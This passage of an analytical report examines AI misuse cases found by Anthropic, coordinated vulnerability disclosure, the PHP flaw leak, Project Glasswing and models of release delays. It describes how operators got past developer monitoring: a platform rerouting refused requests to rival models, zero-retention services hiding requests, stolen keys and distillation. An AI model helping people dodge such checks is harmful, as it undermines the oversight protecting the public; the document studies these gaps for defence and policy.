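- A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Few real people seem to have read them.
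- One man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce at least 300 false stories for rural viewers, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".
- A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026 they talked to at least 25,000 people.

Other cases went far beyond anything GPT-2 could have done. A lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. A group in northern Yemen had Claude write guidance software for a rocket, then test-fired the rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to explain why.

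This is much better evidence of misuse than OpenAI could collect in 2019. Pre-release testers could have measured how well Claude plays a character, but they would have had little reason to predict the dating apps. Monitoring can also catch an operation early, because Anthropic sees propaganda while somebody is still writing it, whereas a social media company sees it only after publication. But monitoring was late in other cases, since the activist's campaign ran for a month and the rocket had already flown.

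Nearly all the cases involved Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in these investigations, a case of copying. It credits its safeguards for the lack of cyberattacks using these models. That is plausible, but the models were also available for only part of the period, and some only to selected organisations.

### What a developer cannot see

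A developer sees only what happens on its own service. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the surveillance, because the finished system uses AI models on local computers.

Users can also take a refused request to a competitor's model. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked work on a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of biologists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer had built a mechanism to send a request to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse it. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other laboratories,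 but the developer returned within days under new identities.

The same platform hid its users' requests by sending them through a zero-data-retention service, which does not store what customers send. Businesses have good reasons to want such a service, since their requests may contain trade secrets or medical records, but it leaves investigators with no stored requests to review. Anthropic argues that providers need to retain at least some data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely, so better monitoring would reduce some legitimate customers' privacy.

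A developer may learn little even from the requests it stores. The activist used stolen access keys, so the attacks seemed to come from the keys' owners. The dating personas' instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation exposed the fraud. Outsiders sometimes notice what a developer misses. Two of the nine propaganda investigations began with tips, one from a group that tracks Russian influence and one from OpenAI.

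Finally, a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and counts more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July 2026. The copies do not inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot see who uses them. Distillation is one of several reasons substitutes now appear faster than they did in 2019.

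Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations against its competitors. Amodei's September essay, published two days later, called for tighter controls on distillation, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. The accusations may still be true, but readers have to take much of the evidence on trust, as they did with GPT-2.

They also cannot measure how much misuse Anthropic misses. The company says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a count of bans does not show how many offenders kept their accounts. The missing number is again *d*, the probability that the company notices misuse. An auditor could estimate it by opening accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and counting how many Anthropic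 catches. METR's team at Anthropic could not check the real cases because its access excludes customer data.

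## The 90-day rule for software flaws and AI-found weaknesses

Computer security has long had a rule for when to publish software flaws, while OpenAI had no rule for how long each stage of GPT-2's release should last. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details after a deadline, commonly 90 days. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the vendor time to release a repair, or patch, before most attackers know about the flaw. It delays the publication of one finding, whereas Anthropic's Project Glasswing delayed general access to a whole model.

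In *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which supports the web programming language PHP, tells maintainers not to mention a flaw in public until a fixed version exists. Even a public change labelled "fix SQL injection in login handler" counts as disclosure, because attackers can read the label.

### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the deadline as a game between a software vendor and a coordinator acting in the public interest. The coordinator chooses how long to keep the flaw secret, and the vendor chooses when to release the patch. If left alone, the vendor patches too late, because it pays the whole cost of hurried engineering but bears only part of the harm to its customers. Publication hurts the vendor as well as its users, so the coordinator can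 threaten to publish to get the patch sooner.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, finishing a patch in *t* days costs the vendor $8.1 million divided by *t*, so a 90-day patch costs $90,000 and a 30-day patch costs $270,000. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know about it cause losses of $1,000 a day. Once it is public, losses rise to $20,000 a day until the patch arrives. The vendor bears a quarter of all losses, through lost customers and lawsuits.

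If the flaw stays secret until the patch is ready, the total cost is:

8,100,000 / *t* + 1,000 × *t*

This is lowest at *t* = √(8,100,000 / 1,000), or 90 days. But the vendor counts only $250 of each day's losses, so it would rather take √(8,100,000 / 250), or 180 days.

| Deadline | Patch released | Engineering cost | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 40 | $201,000 | $805,000 | $1,006,000 |
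| 30 days | Day 40 | $201,000 | $235,000 | $436,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| No deadline | Day 180 | $45,000 | $180,000 | $225,000 |

With a 90-day deadline, the vendor finishes the patch on day 90, because taking another day would save it $1,000 in engineering but add $5,000 to its share of the losses. A 30-day deadline is too expensive to meet, so the vendor misses it, and attackers have ten days to exploit the published flaw before it is patched.

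The example assumes that everybody installs the patch at once and that the vendor can patch faster by spending more. It also leaves out the quality of the patch. A rushed patch may be a bad one, although Arora and colleagues find that giving the vendor more time does not always produce a better patch.

OpenAI chose a different policy for flaws it finds in other people's software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines open-ended by default, because OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which would take longer to fix. OpenAI can still publish a flaw when it thinks the public interest requires it. The policy gives overworked maintainers more time, but it removes most of the pressure to fix flaws that a deadline creates.

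### How AI shortens the defenders' head start

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) write in *The Oracle's Gambit* that coordinated disclosure works when attackers don't yet know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before anyone else rediscovers it, and attackers need longer to reverse-engineer the patch than users need to install it. They argue that AI is weakening all three conditions.

If many people can cheaply search the same code with similar models, attackers are more likely to know about a flaw already, or to find it while the vendor is fixing it. Suppose that attackers are equally likely to find it on any day and take *m* days on average. The chance that they still haven't found it after 90 days is e^(−90/*m*), which is 78% if *m* is a year but only 5% if *m* is a month.

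AI can also help write and test patches, but someone must still decide whether a change will break other software, and reports of flaws are arriving faster. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, a Japanese account of the PHP flaws discussed below, reports that PHP's developers published 15 flaws from July 2026 onwards. In the same period, they also had to deal with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

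Attackers can work out what flaw a patch fixes by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. Landolt and colleagues say the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, describes a similar change in AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). A demonstration attack used to take a month or two to appear, and criminals' ready-made tools took another month or two to include it, but Daniel says this now takes hours or days. He adds that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of flaws, with no sign of an increase, so most flaws will not cause an emergency.

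A shorter deadline would reduce the harm from faster rediscovery. In the example above, if AI quadrupled the losses from a secret flaw to $4,000 a day, the best deadline would halve to 45 days. But no deadline can slow attackers who learn about the flaw from the patch. Users have to install patches faster to protect themselves from those attackers.

### HAWK: a weakness with no users to protect

Some weaknesses need hardly any secrecy. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a candidate in a selection process run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Digital signatures let a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, at a cost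 of about $100,000.

According to The Hacker News (2026), the HAWK team withdrew the scheme the next day, after confirming that the attack roughly halves the "block size" an attacker needs. The work of breaking such a scheme grows exponentially with block size, so the attack is far more than twice as fast.

Anthropic had already consulted HAWK's designers, who helped verify the result. Waiting longer would have protected nobody, because no production system used HAWK. Publication also stopped anyone from adopting it. If banks and browsers had already installed HAWK when the attack appeared, they would have needed time to replace it, and Anthropic would have had a good reason to keep the details secret.

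### PHP: ten weeks of secrecy and a leak

PHP runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Group, which maintains the language, noticed signs that PHP mishandled data when it ran out of memory. Nobody had found a way to attack a website through this, and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs. The group could not agree on a fix, and the work stalled, @IT reports.

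In Arora and colleagues' model, a vendor with no deadline would behave like this, but lack of money explains it at least as well, and a deadline doesn't help a project afford more engineers. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began to examine PHP with OpenAI's help. On 11 August it reported that an attacker could use the old memory problem to run code on a server without a password. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, another security firm, found its first flaw on 19 August, according to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje*. Calif's researcher, Ryan Austin, says he used no models or tools that others could not get. Criminals could therefore probably have found the flaws too, so every week of secrecy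 carried a risk. The risk was reasonable because the repair required major changes to PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*.

The developers planned to release the patch on 22 October, 72 days after Calif's first report. They kept the flaws secret until 20 October, when the flaws' reference numbers and an exaggerated severity score began to circulate online. One person who posted about them was a self-employed consultant whose contact had told him there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The PHP Group brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of the attack. The security company Chainguard also released repaired software more than six hours before the official patch, so attackers could study the repair before most users could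 install it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he published early because attackers were already using the flaw. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP* reports that others dispute this. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* records that Amazon saw an attempt on its decoy servers on 17 October, but the PHP Foundation's director said nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. Amazon and the director could both be right, since an attempt on a decoy is not a break-in. If attackers did have the flaw, Lorenc had a better case for ending the secrecy. But one sighting is weak evidence for a decision that affected most of the web, and the other companies had no chance to release their fixes at the same time.

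Attempted attacks rose from a few hundred into the millions within hours of the official release, according to TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not repair them immediately. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took systems offline. Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice.

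About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Real servers proved harder to attack than a demonstration machine, probably in part because many systems randomise where a program sits in memory. More break-ins may still come to light, but so far the leak seems to have put a lot of strain on administrators and done relatively little harm to users. Without the leak, the official patch would have started much the same race between attackers and administrators a day later.

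Old software was a more lasting problem. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that were no longer officially supported, according to Tom's Hardware. The developers published basic fixes for some of these versions, but many owners had no simple update to install, and attackers could learn from the published details how to reach their systems.

Canann models this problem in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. A patch protects the users who install it and exposes those who don't. Canann concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers could have found the flaw easily themselves. If Austin is right about his tools, PHP met that condition, and longer secrecy would have given the owners of old websites a false sense of security.

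### Who hears first

Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a five-stage process that OpenAI proposed for such flaws after the PHP release. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a repair. They then tell the organisations that need a head start, next bring in governments, and then tell more software distributors and hosting companies. After the patch comes out, they help people install it. The maintainers decide whom to tell early, based on each organisation's protective role, the time it needs and its ability to keep the flaw secret.

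Telling more organisations about a flaw before it is made public protects more users but makes a leak more likely. If ten organisations know about a flaw and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that none does is about 90%. With 100 organisations, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Secrecy also limits what organisations that know about a flaw can do to protect their own customers. In *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, the network company Fastly criticises another vendor for switching on a filter against the PHP attack before the official release. Attackers can test which requests such a filter blocks and infer the flaw. Fastly competes with that vendor for customers, but its technical point is sound.

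OpenAI would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked or attackers began to use it. The company has not decided how long flaws should stay secret, and has asked maintainers and researchers for their views.

### The dispute over cryptography

A weakness in cryptography can take much longer than 90 days to repair, because users may have to replace the underlying mathematics in every product that relies on it. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods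 or the exact dates of discovery. They urged everyone to move to the new standards and plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

As well as secrecy, the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, a request The New York Times had reported two days earlier. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to continue the work, in close coordination with it.

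The companies announced no pause in their statement, but The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already paused such work. The NSA is also considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these ideas would become binding rules.

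Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in early December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cite her argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. If American companies stop looking for weaknesses, defenders will learn of them later. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made a similar objection to the NSA's plans, telling Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead.

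A pause still has some merit. Each new attack that a company discovers is one more secret that a thief could steal, and users need time to change their systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what customers could do with them. A company that stopped testing might release a model without knowing that it could break a widely used code. The NSA's request for small teams is easier to defend than a complete halt, because small teams could keep testing while limiting the number of people who might leak a result. Giving the agency a first look is harder to defend, because the NSA also breaks foreign codes and might prefer to leave a useful weakness unrepaired.

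Users have to make expensive decisions with little information. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained of having to rely on "whisper networks" and to trust that the laboratories were not hiding attacks. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has confirmed that there is a new and valid discovery. His confirmation makes the warning more credible, but Ethereum's developers still can't tell from it whether they have six months or six years.

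Keeping the method secret protects users while they change their systems, as long as nobody else finds it. Users are much less protected by secrecy about which systems are at risk and how soon, because they need that information to decide what to replace first. OpenAI warned in its proposal after the PHP release that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and naming a code would tell rivals which one to target with their models. But rivals can already guess a good deal from official advice to abandon the older mathematics.

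PHP's developers handled a similar problem by announcing an urgent release in advance, so that administrators could prepare, but withholding the details. The AI companies could likewise name the affected codes and say how quickly users should abandon them, without publishing the attacks. They could also set a date for publishing the methods. Without that date, organisations that find the change expensive have the same reason to delay as a vendor with no deadline.

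## Project Glasswing: early access for defenders

Disclosure rules like the 90-day deadline give defenders time to repair individual flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give them a head start on thousands. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model on their own code and withheld it from everyone else. Landolt and colleagues explain the reasoning for such early access. If both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers keep their old advantage, because they only need a working attack, while defenders must write a patch, test it and wait for people to install it.

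### From February to June

In an October post on X, reported by the newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reports that some partners were already using the model in March. It names twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

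On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, health care and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements first. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5 requests about cybersecurity or biology go to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, went first to selected Glasswing partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

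The first defenders therefore waited about a month, and the public waited about four. But the June release did not give the public the ability that had worried Anthropic. On 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Sending all questions on a subject to a weaker model avoids the need for precision, but honest users, such as the security staff of a small hospital, also get the weaker answers.

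In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its strongest models for qualified security professionals and said that Glasswing's members would move into one of the tiers. Anthropic had hoped to end the deployment delay with a general release, but so far users must qualify for access.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Attackers need to find a flaw in a system and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner never allowed. Anthropic was most worried about the second step. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's skill at writing exploits a primary reason for the restricted rollout.

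*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test using Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already repaired. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total, found a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash any machine running the system. Anthropic had not trained the model for any of this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so the company could not have set the length of a delay before it tested the finished model.

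The British government's testers found much the same as the developer, whose own tests deserve some suspicion because they also advertise its product. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies more to small and badly protected networks than to a large bank's.

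Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is more cautious. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen. It could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Glasswing's partners certainly found many more flaws, but they also had up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have done nearly as well with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data transfer program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere its false alarms were rare, which saves reviewers a lot of time.

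If Epoch AI is right, the restriction mainly kept attackers from writing exploits faster. They could already look for flaws with publicly available models.

### Counting the flaws

The best evidence on what Glasswing achieved comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London collected records of all 176,384 flaws that entered the main international register between January 2024 and October 2026, and of another 720 that appeared only in China's national database. Each record shows whose product has the flaw, when it became public and how severe it is. Separate catalogues list the flaws that attackers are known to have used.

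A simple count before and after April would mislead, because AI tools were improving for everybody. Mosk therefore compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. The main calculation covers October 2025 to September 2026:

log(1 + *N*) = the firm's usual level + the month's general level + *β* × access

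Here *N* is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in a month, and "access" is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β* measures how much faster disclosures grew at the firms with access. Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by roughly 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of flaws that allow above-average damage rose by about 150%.

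Most of the increase seems to come from newly discovered flaws. The number of published flaws found by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. If firms had been clearing out old reports, the median wait between a flaw getting its register number and becoming public would have risen, but it fell from 75 days to 22.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison:

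| Glasswing firms compared with | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| The 27 largest-known Chinese technology firms | About 90% |
| All 267 Chinese firms, with the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 separated out | About 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026 | About 40% |

Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's public models either, so the main estimate may attribute to Mythos some flaws that partners found using Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The 63% figure corrects for this but may overcorrect, because it attributes to Opus some of what partners found with Mythos in March. The 40% figure is low partly because that comparison ends in May, before the biggest rise. Mosk also added Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too. The estimate hardly changed, but the nine Russian firms had only ten recorded flaws in total during the period, which is too few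 for a real test.

The study's main weakness is that Anthropic did not choose its partners at random, but picked very large American companies whose software much of the world depends on. Their results might have diverged from those of Chinese router makers even without access to the model, although Mosk found no clear sign of this in the months before access and no effect when testing a pretend launch in April 2025. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the free credits and senior managers' attention that came with it. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme worked, but weaker evidence that it needed this particular model.

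### What happened to attackers and outside researchers

Mosk found no evidence that publishing twice as many flaws gave attackers twice as many targets. Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall by two thirds simply because firms disclose more flaws. If attackers use six of 400 disclosed flaws one year and six of 1,200 the next, the share falls from 1.5% to 0.5% with no attacks prevented. Something like this seems to have happened. Compared with large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms saw no change in the number of exploited flaws, which was about 6.5 a month across the group. The figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the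 fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

A real reduction in attacks might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared many of that summer's attacks before April. It also depends on users installing patches. Mosk could see when a vendor published a patch but not whether anybody installed it, and owners of old PHP websites can take a long time to do so.

Glasswing also changed where independent researchers work. Large companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and after the launch these researchers had to compete with in-house teams that had a much better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were no more likely to stop working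 altogether. If this pattern is real, some of the benefit spread to firms without access.

However, the shift is small in absolute terms. Researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code found about one fewer flaw there every two years, and part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. Although some established researchers looked elsewhere, total outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024.

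### The backlog

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is a best-case example of early access. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Because Mozilla controls its own code and Firefox normally updates itself, the fixes could reach most users quickly.

Few organisations can work like that. Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of which were still secret. Mosk estimates 36 extra disclosures per firm per month, or roughly 470 a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough, because many of the flaws belonged to other partners and disclosures sped up over the summer. Some flaws, such as those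 in a company's private systems, may also never enter the register. But the comparison may help explain why Mosk found no slowdown in repairs. The study measures how fast vendors fixed publicly disclosed flaws, and most of the new flaws had not been disclosed.

The problem is easiest to see in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects by May:

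| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a human check | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. The patch count was bound to be low so early in the 90-day period, and Anthropic thinks the count missed some. Still, the company admits it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Its spending had gone mainly to model use, with up to $100 million in credits compared with $4 million in donations to groups that support maintainers. In June it said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them.

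A backlog of this size limits how much a delay can help. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027. Many more people will then be able to exploit any flaw that is still unpatched. A longer delay would help only if maintainers used the time to patch flaws, and for that they need money and staff more than further reports.

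Secrecy also makes Anthropic's claims hard to check. To partly address this, Carlini and colleagues published hashes for some of the unpatched flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it reveals nothing about the document's contents. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. An auditor could use the same method to check when a company first learned of a dangerous capability, if the company had to file a hash of its test results on the day it got them.

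### Firms and countries without access

All the launch partners are headquartered in the United States. The June group was more international, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing press reports, lists 14 countries friendly to the United States, none of them in Africa or Latin America. People everywhere benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes its products, but they benefit much less if their bank or power company runs locally written software.

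China and Russia are a harder case. Mosk observes that Anthropic's terms work like an export control, though a private company wrote them. Excluding Chinese firms can also hurt people outside China, because the Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly home routers and cameras. Criminals infect these devices in large numbers and use them as a network that can attack targets in any country.

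There is still a good reason for the exclusion. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to tell a government ministry about flaws in their products within two days, so the ministry could learn of a flaw long before users had a patch. China could also use the model to search American software for flaws just as easily. Anthropic could avoid most of this risk by scanning Chinese routers itself and reporting the flaws to their makers, as it does for open-source projects. That would keep the model out of China's hands, though the ministry would still learn of the flaws.

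Even friendly countries mostly have to wait for access. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but by June about 200 organisations had access.

### Who decided, and what it cost

Anthropic alone decided who could use its model for defence. It has explained its criteria only in outline, saying that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company would not name the organisations it added in June. There may be sound security reasons for this, since a list of members would show attackers where they could steal access. But withholding the names prevents outsiders from checking whether the company applied its criteria fairly. For example, JPMorganChase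 was a launch partner while competitors such as Citigroup and Bank of America were not, and the public cannot tell whether those banks were added in June.

Oracle's disclosures rose from about 28 a month before the launch to more than 700 a month between June and September, according to Mosk's data. Oracle may have joined Glasswing in June, or it may have used other tools. If it used other tools, the case for Glasswing's importance would be weaker.

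Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be better suited to run such work in the long term. That body could hear appeals from rejected applicants and keep the membership list confidential. The US government also wanted a larger role, and Mythos prompted a federal order on government access to models before release.

Anthropic selected its partners carefully, but Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement. Anthropic could learn little about misuse from the trusted users, though one partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

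Amodei wrote in the October post that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible, because competitors were catching up while Anthropic's best model was not on general sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and in one test of 898 real flaws it produced working exploits for 120, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated a seven-month lead over the trend in writing exploits, and a four-month wait would have used up more than half of that.

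The same comparison raises doubts about how much protection the delay provided, because a fairly close substitute was available after two weeks. But OpenAI restricted risky security work in the public version, so an attacker could not simply switch to it. The best Chinese model in another exploit test, GLM-5.2, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview and came out only in June.

Anthropic did not give up all its income from the model. Once partners had used their free credits, they were to pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Fable 5. Anthropic's own staff could use the model throughout. Tech Trenches, which distrusts the company's warnings, points out that they tend to arrive close to product launches and fundraising. That timing doesn't show that the sacrifice was fake, but Anthropic has not published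 the sales forecasts or internal dates that outsiders would need to estimate its size.

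## How long a delay should last: two mathematical models

Two 2026 papers present models for trying to calculate how long a head start like Project Glasswing's should last. Landolt and colleagues model a race between attackers and defenders, and find that a head start of about five and a half months would have been best for Claude Mythos Preview. Commey asks who can get a comparable model some other way during a delay, and shows that the delay can slow defenders more than the attackers it targets. Both papers build on Arora and colleagues' model of disclosure deadlines for software flaws.

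### The race to patch or exploit

In Landolt and colleagues' model, the developer moves first and chooses a window of *W* weeks in which only the defender may use the new AI model, while the attacker keeps the previous generation. If *W* is zero, both get the new AI model on the same day. The developer can also withhold it from both for the whole 48-week game.

The attacker and the defender then race over one to three software flaws, and each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. Users install the patch gradually, and it takes about nine weeks after release for everyone to be protected, based on an industry average of 63 days to repair a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week until all users have the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also reverse-engineer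 it.

Each step has a fixed chance of success per week, which depends on the AI model in use. A step with a weekly chance *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker has a 31% chance per week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit, which makes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same sum for the other cases, with one flaw and no working backwards from patches, gives:

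| Who uses which model | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch is out |
|---|---|---|
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both use Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender uses Mythos Preview, attacker Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both speed up, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. The defender finishes first only when the attacker is a generation behind. The result therefore depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities and very little on the level they share. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview makes attacks about a quarter more frequent but barely changes the defender's losses.

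In the model, the best window is the one that maximizes the benefit to the defender minus a penalty for every week of delay. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, assuming two flaws, that window is 24 weeks. Attacks are then about a fifth less frequent than with an immediate general release.

A legislator should not copy that number. In the same model, the best window is 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two, and real software has thousands. The weekly cost of delay is also assumed, because there are no public data on it, and a higher cost would shorten the window. Landolt and colleagues say their calculation supports early access as a strategy but does not establish a precise duration.

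### A panel of language models

Nobody has measured the weekly chance that an AI model helps somebody finish a patch. Landolt and colleagues therefore had the language model GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each "expert" received the same benchmark results and developers' documents and estimated the chances for five AI models. The researchers averaged these estimates. They then drew 150 random sets of chances for each step from one generation to the next, with a spread that matched the panel's disagreement. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws.

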